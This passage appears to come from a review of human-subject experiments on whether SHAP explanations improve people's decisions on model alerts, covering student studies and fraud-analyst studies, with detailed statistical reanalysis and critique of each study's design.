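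Every case was an alert, meaning that the model had predicted a high income, and the students had to decide whether the person really had one. The researchers measured accuracy on ten alerts. Students judged each alert first without the SHAP chart and then again with it before going on to the next one.

This arrangement removes noise from differences in student ability and alert difficulty, because a strong student or an easy alert raises accuracy equally in both conditions. Any remaining difference between the two answers must come from something that happened between them.

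Students were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues do not report how many of the ten alerts were true positives, so readers cannot tell whether the students did better than someone who accepted every alert.

### McNemar's test

Each pair of answers came from one student looking at one alert. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs, whereas a standard test for comparing two percentages assumes that they come from separate groups. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain that McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. A student who was right both times, or wrong both times, provides no information about whether the chart helped or harmed.

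The researchers had 978 pairs to analyse, out of a possible 1,020. They did not publish the four counts that go into the test, but the statistics they did publish fit roughly these:

| | Right with SHAP | Wrong with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Right without SHAP | 518 | 62 |
| Wrong without SHAP | 74 | 324 |

About 136 answers changed. If the chart made no difference to accuracy, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The expected split would be 68 to 68, and the actual split was about 74 to 62 in favour of SHAP. With $b$ for the answers that became right and $c$ for those that became wrong, the test statistic is

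$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(12-1)^2}{136}\approx 0.89$$

This matches the published value of 0.890, which corresponds to p = 0.346. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The subtraction of 1 is a continuity correction, which Fagerland and colleagues advise against because it makes the test too cautious. Without it, p would be about 0.30, which leads to the same conclusion.

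The reconstructed counts also show a gain of 12 right answers out of 978, which is 1.2 percentage points rather than the 2 points calculated from the rounded percentages.

The researchers ran ten tests, so they required p to be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is called a Bonferroni correction. It reduces the risk that at least one test gives a false positive, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. With 136 changed answers, a significant benefit from SHAP would have required about 85 improvements against 51 new errors, a gain of about 3.5 percentage points.

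### The equivalence test

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference large enough to matter, or that the study had too little data to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test to tell these apart. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out larger differences.

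Weerts and colleagues chose a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the assumption that SHAP raises accuracy by at least 5 points and one of the assumption that it lowers accuracy by at least 5 points. If the data contradict both assumptions, the researcher concludes that the true difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

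The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.18 points, which measures how much the observed gain would vary between repetitions of the experiment. The observed gain of 1.22 points is 3.20 standard errors below +5 and 5.27 standard errors above −5, far enough from each to reject both assumptions (p < 0.001 for each).

A confidence interval leads to the same decision and is easier to read. Tomek and colleagues explain that two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level amount to checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin. Here that interval runs from about −0.7 to +3.2 points, which fits. At the stricter 0.005 level, the 99% interval runs from −1.8 to +4.3, which also fits. These calculations treat the 978 pairs as independent, but each student supplied about ten of them, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

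The researchers added the equivalence test after they had seen the data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin beforehand, since otherwise a researcher can pick one that the result satisfies. There is no sign that this happened here, since 5 points is a round number and the result would have passed with any margin above 4.3. But Weerts and colleagues don't explain why they chose 5 points, and whether a difference of that size is negligible depends on the application. A bank that processes 10,000 alerts a month would make 500 more correct decisions with a gain of 5 points. If the bank considered any gain above 2 points worthwhile, the same data would be inconclusive, because the 90% interval extends to 3.2.

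The equivalence test also concerns the average over all ten alerts. Under the first hypothesis, the benefit would depend on how reasonable the explanation was, which this experiment did not measure. SHAP might have helped students on some alerts and misled them on others, with the two effects nearly cancelling out. The roughly 74 improvements and 62 new errors are compatible with this, but equally compatible with students changing their minds more or less at random.

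### Sticking to the first answer

In this experiment, students always saw the version without SHAP first, which could have distorted the result in two ways. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial judgement, may have made them reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide some of the chart's benefit. Students also had a second chance to think about every alert, which may have improved their answers even if the chart was useless.

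Studies that varied when people see an AI's output provide decent evidence for the first effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and the other saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

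Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found something similar among people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, participants were less likely to follow the AI's advice when they received it only after giving an answer that contradicted it than when it appeared with the photographs. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, because participants rejected some good advice as well as some bad advice.

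These studies differ from the SHAP experiment because their participants gave a first answer before seeing any AI output. The students in the SHAP experiment already had the prediction and the confidence score when they first answered, so only the chart was new. That might make anchoring weaker, because the students were not being contradicted, or stronger, because they had already weighed the model's prediction and a chart that breaks down the same score gives little reason to start again. Research on anchoring is also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier experiments with lay participants. One found slightly better predictions when people answered first, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice.

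Radiology researchers are familiar with the question of whether a second look improves accuracy, since they often have doctors read the same images first without software and then with it. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of mammograms, used this order and defended it by arguing that remembering an image does not make a reader more accurate. That argument is reasonable when doctors spend hours reading other images in between, but less convincing when the same alert reappears immediately and the participant can keep thinking about it.

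The two effects work in opposite directions and nobody measured either of them, so the 1.2 points can't be corrected for them. A small change to the design, showing half of the repeated alerts without a chart, would have measured the second effect. The improvement on those alerts would have shown how much another look helps by itself.

In research on AI advice, participants commonly give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes. Researchers use this order because it directly shows how much the advice changes a person's answer, and it works well for that purpose. But an analyst normally opens an alert with everything already on the screen, and the first experiment cannot show how students would have used the chart if they had seen everything at once.

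### Mental effort with five features

Before the ten alerts used to measure accuracy, the students had worked through ten others used to measure mental effort. They judged five alerts without the SHAP chart and then five different ones with it, rating their effort on each from 1 to 9. The average was 4.74 without the chart and 4.81 with it (p = 0.51). The researchers also ran an equivalence test on these ratings, with a margin of half a point. It showed equivalence, with a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.10 to +0.23, well within the margin.

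The effort comparison is less reliable than the accuracy comparison because no student saw the same alert in both conditions and all of them saw the SHAP alerts last. Any difference could be due to the alerts themselves, practice or tiredness. Two of the five SHAP alerts required significantly less effort than the other three, and the researchers excluded them on the grounds that some cases are easier regardless of the explanation. That may well be true of these two, but nobody judged them without a chart, so the chart may have made them easier. Excluding them raised the SHAP average, so the reported difference of 0.07 probably overstates how much effort SHAP required.

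The researchers had not expected SHAP to save effort with so few features. The finding that the chart did not noticeably add to students' effort is useful to designers, but it does not test the hypothesis that SHAP makes complicated cases easier.

### The crossover with student grades

For the second experiment, the researchers switched to data about pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. A new random forest used 13 features, including age, absences and previous failures, to predict whether a pupil would reach the pass mark in mathematics.

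The researchers also wanted to measure how reasonable the explanations were. In the preliminary test, 20 students each assessed ten of 20 pupil records, marking whether each feature value made the predicted outcome more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers then calculated how well these judgements agreed with the SHAP values, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the features at the top and bottom of the ranking. They describe agreement as strong for most records, but they counted any correlation above 0.20 as strong, and many readers would call 0.20 weak on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1.

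The main experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science who knew the basics of SHAP. The researchers divided them at random into two groups and the alerts into two sets, A and B. The first group saw set A with SHAP charts and set B without, and the second group saw the reverse. Participants alternated between the sets, so practice and tiredness affected both conditions almost equally. After every alert, they wrote the reasons for their answer.

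| | Same alert twice (experiment 1) | Crossover (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges an alert in both conditions | The same student | Different students |
| Some students are better than others | Cancels out | Cancels out, because everyone works in both conditions |
| Some alerts are easier than others | Cancels out | Cancels out between the groups |
| Benefit of a second look | Counts as a benefit of SHAP | Does not arise |
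| Reluctance to change an answer | May hide a benefit of SHAP | Does not arise |
| Learning from charts on earlier alerts | Possible | Possible |
| Precision for the same number of participants | High | Lower |

Weerts and colleagues preferred the crossover because participants saw all the information at once, as they would at work, and because one experiment could now test all three hypotheses. But in a crossover, seeing a chart on one alert may also affect how participants judge later alerts without one. For example, someone who has seen a large bar for absences may pay attention to absences on the next alert. This carry-over would make the two conditions more alike and could hide an effect.

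Longer breaks are one way to reduce carry-over. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight doctors read every case twice, once with the software and once without, at least eight weeks apart. The gap was mainly meant to let the doctors forget the cases. It would be less effective against lessons about the model, such as "absences matter a lot", which people can remember for much longer than a particular pupil.

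### What the second null result allows

The researchers analysed accuracy with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a correct answer while accounting for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the alerts. The model had terms for SHAP, for the agreement between SHAP and human intuition, and for the interaction between the two. They included the interaction to test whether the chart helped more when it matched what people expected.

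The coefficient for SHAP was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96 (p = 0.76). This coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so SHAP multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.12}\approx1.13$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.61.

To see what that means in percentages, suppose that people get 60% of alerts right without SHAP. The researchers do not report raw accuracy for the second experiment, so this figure comes from the first. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

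| | Odds ratio | Odds with SHAP | Accuracy with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.49 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Estimate | 1.13 | 1.69 | 63% |
| Upper limit | 2.61 | 3.92 | 80% |

The data from the second experiment are therefore compatible with SHAP lowering accuracy by 18 percentage points or raising it by 20. The first experiment ruled out a gain of 5 points, so it is better evidence that SHAP has no effect, although summaries report both results as "no significant difference". Weerts and colleagues ran no equivalence test for the second experiment, and one with a margin of 5 points would certainly have failed.

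The interval is wide partly because of the study's design. With 57 people and 14 alerts, the researchers had at most 798 answers, half of them with SHAP. Even a simple comparison of the two halves would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, because the answers to the same alert came from different people.

The interaction term probably widened the interval much further. In a regression with an interaction, the coefficient for SHAP describes an alert for which the agreement between SHAP and intuition is exactly zero, unless the researchers first subtracted the average agreement from each score, which they do not mention doing. Most records in the preliminary test scored above 0.20, so the estimate concerns an unusual kind of alert on which the experiment had little data. For an agreement of 0.30, the estimates combine to 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.33, an odds ratio of about 1.4, which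 would raise accuracy from 60% to 68%. The interaction coefficient of 0.70 is too uncertain (−1.98 to 3.38) for this to indicate a benefit, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate an interval for the combined figure. A researcher who repeats this analysis should centre the agreement score and also report the plain accuracy in each condition.

The most surprising result is that people appeared to be less accurate on alerts where the SHAP values matched human intuition. The coefficient for agreement was −7.17 (95% interval −13.47 to −0.87, p = 0.026), so an increase of 0.10 in agreement would roughly halve the odds of a correct answer. The result does not meet the researchers' threshold of 0.005, and with only 14 alerts, two or three unusual ones could produce it. One possible reason for the effect is that the model and the participants share the same intuitions. They would then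 tend to be wrong about the same pupils, and neither the prediction nor a reasonable-looking chart would make anyone suspicious. Weerts and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

### Time and effort with thirteen features

Only the second experiment measured time, and its timing data produced no usable result. The researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which assumes that the deviations between its estimates and the actual times follow a bell curve. The deviations did not follow one, even after the researchers transformed the data, so they drew no conclusion about time. Their summary of the experiment nevertheless lists time among the outcomes that showed no significant difference. The second hypothesis is more accurately described as untested. A permutation test might have provided an answer, because it does not assume a bell curve. It reshuffles the condition labels many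 times and checks how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

Mental effort was 0.27 points higher with SHAP on the nine-point scale, again for an alert with zero agreement (95% interval −0.11 to 0.65, p = 0.167). This result is also inconclusive because the interval extends beyond the half-point difference that the researchers treated as negligible in the first experiment.

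The interaction with agreement was −0.94, which would mean that SHAP saves effort when its reasons are intuitive, as the third hypothesis predicted. The published interval, −1.16 to 0.272, cannot be right, because the estimate should lie in the middle. A lower limit of −2.16 would fit both the estimate and the p-value of 0.129, so −1.16 is probably a misprint. The interval includes zero with either limit.

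### The reasons participants gave

After the first experiment, the students discussed the ten accuracy alerts in small groups and wrote reports on how someone could have told the true positives from the false positives. Weerts and colleagues sorted the evidence mentioned in 22 reports. The groups referred most often to the feature values, followed by the confidence score. Some also mentioned the true outcome of a similar case.

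Students used the SHAP chart mainly to check the confidence score. If the reasons looked sensible, they took this as support for the prediction; otherwise, they adjusted the score in their heads. One group argued that a person's probability was too low because a positive capital gain had pulled it down, which they found counter-intuitive. The charts rarely changed students' initial beliefs.

That group behaved as a thoughtful user would under the first hypothesis. But as with the similar capital gain example in the SHAP documentation, the pattern may have been real. If so, the students were wrong to raise the score again.

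The researchers note that the students may have described how they thought one should decide instead of how they had decided, because they wrote these reports afterwards and in groups. The researchers also worry about the students' reliance on the confidence score, because such scores are often poorly calibrated. For example, far more or far fewer than 80% of the cases with a score of 80% may be positive. The researchers do not report whether their random forest was poorly calibrated, so it is unclear whether relying on its scores was a problem.

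The second experiment avoided the hindsight problem by asking for reasons straight after each answer. The researchers compared how often words appeared in the reasons given with and without SHAP, and read the reasons wherever the difference was large. They found differences in reasoning on five of the 14 alerts.

| Alert | Feature | SHAP value | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
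| A2 | Number of absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| A4 | Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| A7 | Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| B3 | Number of absences | 0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| B6 | Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The largest SHAP values in this data set were mostly between 0.07 and 0.11, so two of the five features had a long bar and two had a medium one. This fits the idea that a long bar draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook. The feature for paid maths classes does not fit, because its bar was tiny. The researchers found no feature that people stopped mentioning when they had the chart, so the chart seems to have added to their reasoning without replacing any of it.

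These counts come from a search through many words on many alerts, and such a search will always find some large differences. Even the first row is borderline on its own, since an exact test on 2 of 20 against 11 of 29 gives p of about 0.05. The pattern is believable because all five differences go in the same direction and it would be unsurprising for people to write about what a chart had just shown them. It is less clear that they also decided differently, because a participant who would have rejected the alert anyway can add absences to the list of reasons without changing the answer.

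### From students to experts

Weerts and colleagues wanted to find out whether SHAP helps "real human domain experts", but they tested students. They acknowledge that the tasks were simplified, yet they still draw a conclusion about experts, which is that they cannot say SHAP is useful to them for processing alerts. That conclusion is correct. They also suggest that SHAP explanations alone are "not that useful" for this work, but this depends on whether results from students apply to experts.

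Students were a good choice in one respect, because they knew some machine learning, and those in the second experiment knew the basics of SHAP. Lack of training could explain why the crowdworkers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not benefit from SHAP, but it is a much weaker explanation here. Many fraud analysts and doctors will understand a SHAP chart less well than these students did, so the first experiment is a serious problem for the claim that a readable chart is enough to improve judgement.

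But the students lacked the additional knowledge that an expert is supposed to contribute. In the income task they saw the same five features as the model and knew nothing else about the person, so they could compare the chart only with their general ideas about who earns a lot of money. A fraud analyst may know that a certain delivery address has been linked to fraud before, or that a strange-looking purchase is normal for a particular trade. If participants don't have such knowledge, the experiment cannot detect a benefit that depends on it, however many students take part.

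The stakes were also different, since nobody lost money when a student misjudged a census record. In the X-ray study, Fogliato and colleagues found that showing the AI's output from the start made radiologists agree with it more in general, but hardly increased their agreement on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. The radiologists used the tool differently when more was at stake, and a classroom exercise won't show this difference.

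Experts would not necessarily benefit more than the students did. They may have fixed routines that leave no room for a chart, and Fogliato and colleagues note that experts are sometimes reluctant to use AI advice at all. They may also be so skilled that they always check the features with the longest bars first. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), by the same researchers, uses a different aid for fraud analysts, a display of similar past cases. The students' results set neither a minimum nor a maximum for SHAP's possible effect on professionals who work on their own cases.

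## Testing with professionals: two studies of fraud analysts

Two experiments tested SHAP with the same three fraud analysts, who did their usual work of reviewing suspicious purchases at an online merchant. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that the analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the model's score nor an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a more realistic version and found that the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations only slowed them down.

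These conclusions differ mainly about the score. SHAP did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions in either experiment compared with the score alone.

Both teams used the merchant's working model, a random forest, and transactions that it had scored in the uncertain middle range. Both compared SHAP with LIME and TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method for tree models, and showed all three in the same red-and-green display of six features. The analysts first saw the transaction data alone, then with the score, and finally with both the score and an explanation. The designs differed as follows.

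| | Jesus and colleagues (2021) | Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the sample | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Accept or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, irrelevant features |
| Measure of good decisions | Accuracy and error rates | Percent dollar regret |
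| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |

### The results at 50% fraud

The 2021 results are worth giving in full because later summaries of them conflict.

| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest transactions declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
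| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Showing the analysts the score lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues count this as significant because their threshold was 0.10. Accuracy was 8.7 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone, but neither this gain nor those with LIME and TreeInterpreter were significant.

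Someone who reads only the abstract could easily miss this, because it states that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score, and the lack of significance is reported only in the results section. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier team attributed "a statistically significant accuracy increase" to the explanations, but the only significant difference in accuracy was the loss from showing the score.

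The gain with SHAP is still large enough to take seriously. The published percentages are consistent with 100 correct decisions out of 196 with the score and 178 out of 298 with SHAP. A simple comparison of these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, and correcting for testing three explainers raises it to about 0.17. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 transactions per explainer to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 8 or 9 points.

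But the gain may reflect how poorly these experienced analysts did with the score alone more than any benefit from SHAP. With the score alone, they declined 25% of the frauds and 20% of the honest transactions, so they could barely tell the two apart. They also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level, fell from 0.41 with data only to −0.02 with the score. However, the published agreement rates are consistent with as few as ten shared transactions, so the kappa values are weak evidence.

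### How the base rate changes accuracy

Accuracy depends on how common fraud is in the sample, even if the analysts' behaviour stays the same. If fraud makes up a share $\pi$ of the transactions,

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{frauds caught}+(1-\pi)\times\text{honest transactions approved}$$

With SHAP in 2021, the analysts caught 31.1% of the frauds and approved 88.0% of the honest transactions. If 15% of transactions are fraudulent, these rates give an accuracy of 0.15 × 31.1 + 0.85 × 88.0 = 79.5%. The middle column of this table shows the same calculation for every condition.

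| Condition | 2021 accuracy at 50% fraud | 2021 decisions reweighted to 15% fraud | 2024 accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Approving everything | 50.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Reweighting the same decisions moves the data-only condition from first place to fourth. With explanations, the analysts caught fewer frauds than with data only but also declined fewer honest customers, and the second difference matters much more when 85% of customers are honest. So the finding that analysts do best without the model holds only for a sample in which half the transactions are fraudulent, a rate these analysts never see at work.

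Because 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, approving all of them would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition. But accuracy is a poor measure of their work, because it gives a missed fraud the same weight as a declined honest sale.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way at both fraud rates, which is doubtful. The analysts declined at most a quarter of the transactions in a sample where half were fraudulent. This fits the suggestion by Amarasinghe and colleagues that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse on a balanced sample. A score calibrated to the real fraud rate would also understate the risk in such a sample.

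Even so, the reweighted figures from the two experiments differ mainly in the score condition, where they are 10 points apart. They are within half a point of each other for data only and within 3 points for each explainer. The apparent conflict therefore comes mostly from the 196 decisions made in that condition in 2021. Chance alone would rarely produce a 10-point gap, and nobody knows what else went wrong there. Citing the 2021 experiment as evidence that explanations repair the damage done by a score means relying on its least stable number.

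### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions as a percentage of what it would earn if every decision were right. For transactions with dollar values $v_i$, it is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{honest, declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{fraud, approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{honest}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

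The future value of a customer, as a multiple of the current purchase, is $\lambda=3$. Customers had returned 2.3 times on average within a year, and the researchers extended this to several years. If the merchant declines an honest purchase, it loses the sale with probability $\beta=0.5$, because some customers pay with another card, and it loses the customer with probability $\delta=0.1$. A missed fraud costs $\alpha=3$ times the purchase, including the risk of attracting more fraud.

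Declining an honest $100 purchase therefore costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs 3 × $100 = $300. Each honest $100 purchase adds $400 to the possible revenue, $100 now and $300 later.

Both the published paper and the preprint give the fraud weight as −3. With that value, every missed fraud would reduce the regret. The preprint describes the weight as "a penalty of three times the transaction value", which requires a positive 3. A minus sign would be right in a formula for revenue, where a missed fraud is a loss, so the two formulas were probably mixed up. The published results also fit a positive 3. The reported regret in the score condition is 8.9%, and if all transactions had the same value, the error rates in that condition would give about 9% with +3 and about −4% with −3.

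These costs change which decision is best. If the probability of fraud is $p$, approving a $100 purchase costs $300p$ dollars on average and declining it costs $80(1-p)$. The two costs are equal at $p=80/380$, or 21%. An analyst who puts the risk at 30% should decline the purchase if escalation is not an option, even though the customer is probably honest. If analysts were scored on accuracy, that decision would be marked wrong seven times out of ten.

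Approving everything also no longer looks like a good strategy. For 100 purchases of $100, 15 of them fraudulent, it would cost 15 × $300 = $4,500 out of a possible $34,000, a regret of 13.2%. Declining everything would cost $6,800, a regret of 20%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues treated every escalated transaction as correctly decided but added 600 seconds to its decision time to account for the senior analyst's work. An analyst who escalated every transaction would have zero regret but an average decision time of over ten minutes, so readers need to consider regret and decision time together.

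The researchers chose the costs after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts, so they could have picked values that suited a conclusion. But they also tried many other combinations, with fraud weights from 1 to 6 and future customer values from 0 to 5, and none produced a significant difference in regret between any two conditions.

### The results at 15% fraud

| Condition | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest declined | Escalated |
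|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
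| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03) but hardly changed the regret. The analysts caught the same share of frauds as before. Their accuracy rose because they declined fewer honest customers, and declining an honest customer costs the merchant less than missing a fraud. Measuring only accuracy would have suggested that the score led to better decisions, when its main benefit to the merchant was speed.

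Adding TreeSHAP raised regret from 8.9% to 9.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but the only significant change in performance was in the analysts' time, which rose by 16 seconds (p = 0.01). TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts significantly, but LIME did not.

About 6 of those 16 seconds came from escalations. The 600 seconds added for each escalation raise the average by 13 seconds when analysts escalate 2.2% of transactions and by 19 seconds when they escalate 3.2%, a difference of only five transactions in 500. The analysts themselves spent the other 10 seconds. In 2021, the same three people had taken only 1 second longer with SHAP than with the score. The slowdown is plausible because the analysts had more to read on the screen, but its size is uncertain.

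The benefit of the score also depends heavily on the assumed ten minutes of a senior analyst's time. The score saved 28 seconds per transaction, about 22 of which came from fewer escalations.

The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP. This is the most worrying result for SHAP, and Amarasinghe and colleagues do not discuss it. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 27 points lower with TreeSHAP to 5 points higher. The experiment had more transactions per condition than the 2021 one but only about half as many frauds in the SHAP condition. A realistic fraud rate makes the results easier to apply but leaves less data on frauds, the rare cases that matter most.

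A narrow interval for accuracy can hide this problem. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy between TreeSHAP and the score is roughly −4 to +4 points, which would pass an equivalence test with the 5-point margin that Weerts and colleagues used, but most of that precision comes from honest transactions.

The analysts caught fewer frauds in each of the five explanation conditions, including the two placebos, than with the score alone. The preprint also reports that they declined significantly fewer transactions with most of the real explanations. Any list of reasons may make people more lenient, but the analysts saw all the explanations after the score-only transactions, so they may instead have become more lenient over the weeks.

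### More confidence without better decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information they had. They were "sure" of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. Amarasinghe and colleagues report significant increases over the score only for TreeInterpreter and LIME, so the evidence that explanations made the analysts more confident is weaker for SHAP. But SHAP did make them think they were better informed, and they gave the information one of the top two ratings for 64% of transactions with TreeSHAP, against 54% with the score alone (p < 0.001).

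None of this showed in their decisions. If the analysts had been more certain, they should have escalated less, but they did not. Ratings of this kind are also unstable. In the study published in 2021, the analysts said that LIME sped them up less than the other two explainers did. In the study published three years later, the same analysts were most confident with LIME. The two studies asked different questions, but a company that chose its explainer by asking the analysts could have picked a different one each time.

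The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were nonsense. One placebo listed six features drawn at random from the model's inputs. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the house number or the last two digits of the card number. Each feature was coloured red or green at random. The analysts' confidence fell back to about what it was with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had no model at all, although they still had the transaction data and the score. Yet they decided about as well as with real explanations, with a regret of 9.0% for random features and 9.7% for irrelevant ones.

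So an expert can correctly judge that one explanation is better than another and still not benefit from the better one. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, an explanation lists things the analysts have already noticed and gives them little help in finding the model's mistakes.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

Three participants are too few to usefully assign to conditions at random, so Amarasinghe and colleagues randomised the transactions instead. Each condition received a random set of transactions, and each analyst worked in every condition, as in a crossover design, so differences between transactions and between analysts roughly cancel out. A regression that controlled for analyst and transaction value gave almost the same slowdown with TreeSHAP, 15.9 seconds (p = 0.02).

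This supports a conclusion about these three people but is much weaker evidence about other analysts. SHAP may help some people and hinder others, and the sample for finding that out is three people, however many transactions each reviews. Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that they tested every analyst available for this work. That is a good answer for the merchant, which only needs to know what its own staff will do, but not for a bank that wants to apply the result to a department of fifty.

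Randomising transactions also doesn't control for the order of the conditions. TreeSHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw, and the placebos came last. The analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08) and escalated more often (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos, which is more likely than SHAP being worse than random features. The same objection applies to the main comparison between TreeSHAP and the score, because the analysts did most of their adjusting to the new display while using TreeSHAP. Starting each analyst with a different explainer would have spread this adjustment across the explainers without requiring more participants.

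The analysts also received no feedback, so they could not learn when a long red bar was worth following. In interviews after the experiment, they said that in their normal work they regularly hear how well they are doing and which transactions they got wrong. They also asked for context that the bars lack, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions.

All the transactions came from the range where the model was unsure. Explanations may be less clear-cut there than for very high or very low scores, so the result may not carry over to a hospital that reviews only its highest-risk patients. But a human expert may also have the most to add in uncertain cases.

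A later experiment partly answers the objection about numbers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud data set and four public ones on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation, in random order. None of the versions significantly improved accuracy.

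The intervals are still wide. For the version closest to interventional SHAP, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those without an explanation, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.09. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this interval would put their accuracy with one between 68% and 81%, which is consistent with a large loss but only a small gain. For conditional SHAP, the same calculation gives 73% to 85%.

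Conditional SHAP also raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. The version closest to interventional SHAP multiplied them by 1.11, which was not statistically significant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations which raise confidence without improving accuracy may encourage people to rely on the model too much. The experiment is less realistic than the one by Amarasinghe and colleagues because many of the reviews concerned public data sets, but its larger group and randomised conditions address two of that study's weaknesses.

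### Matching a study to the real setting

Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* how hard it was to fit the fraud experiment around the analysts' regular jobs. They recommend defining a concrete use with the people who do the work, choosing which explanations to test along with baselines that have none, and narrowing the choice with less demanding tests before running the study with professionals. One such test uses simulated users, as *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes for the same fraud task. The two fraud experiments suggest the following procedure for that final study.

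1. Find out which cases actually reach a person, and sample at random from those. If the merchant's software approves or declines the rest automatically, leave them out.

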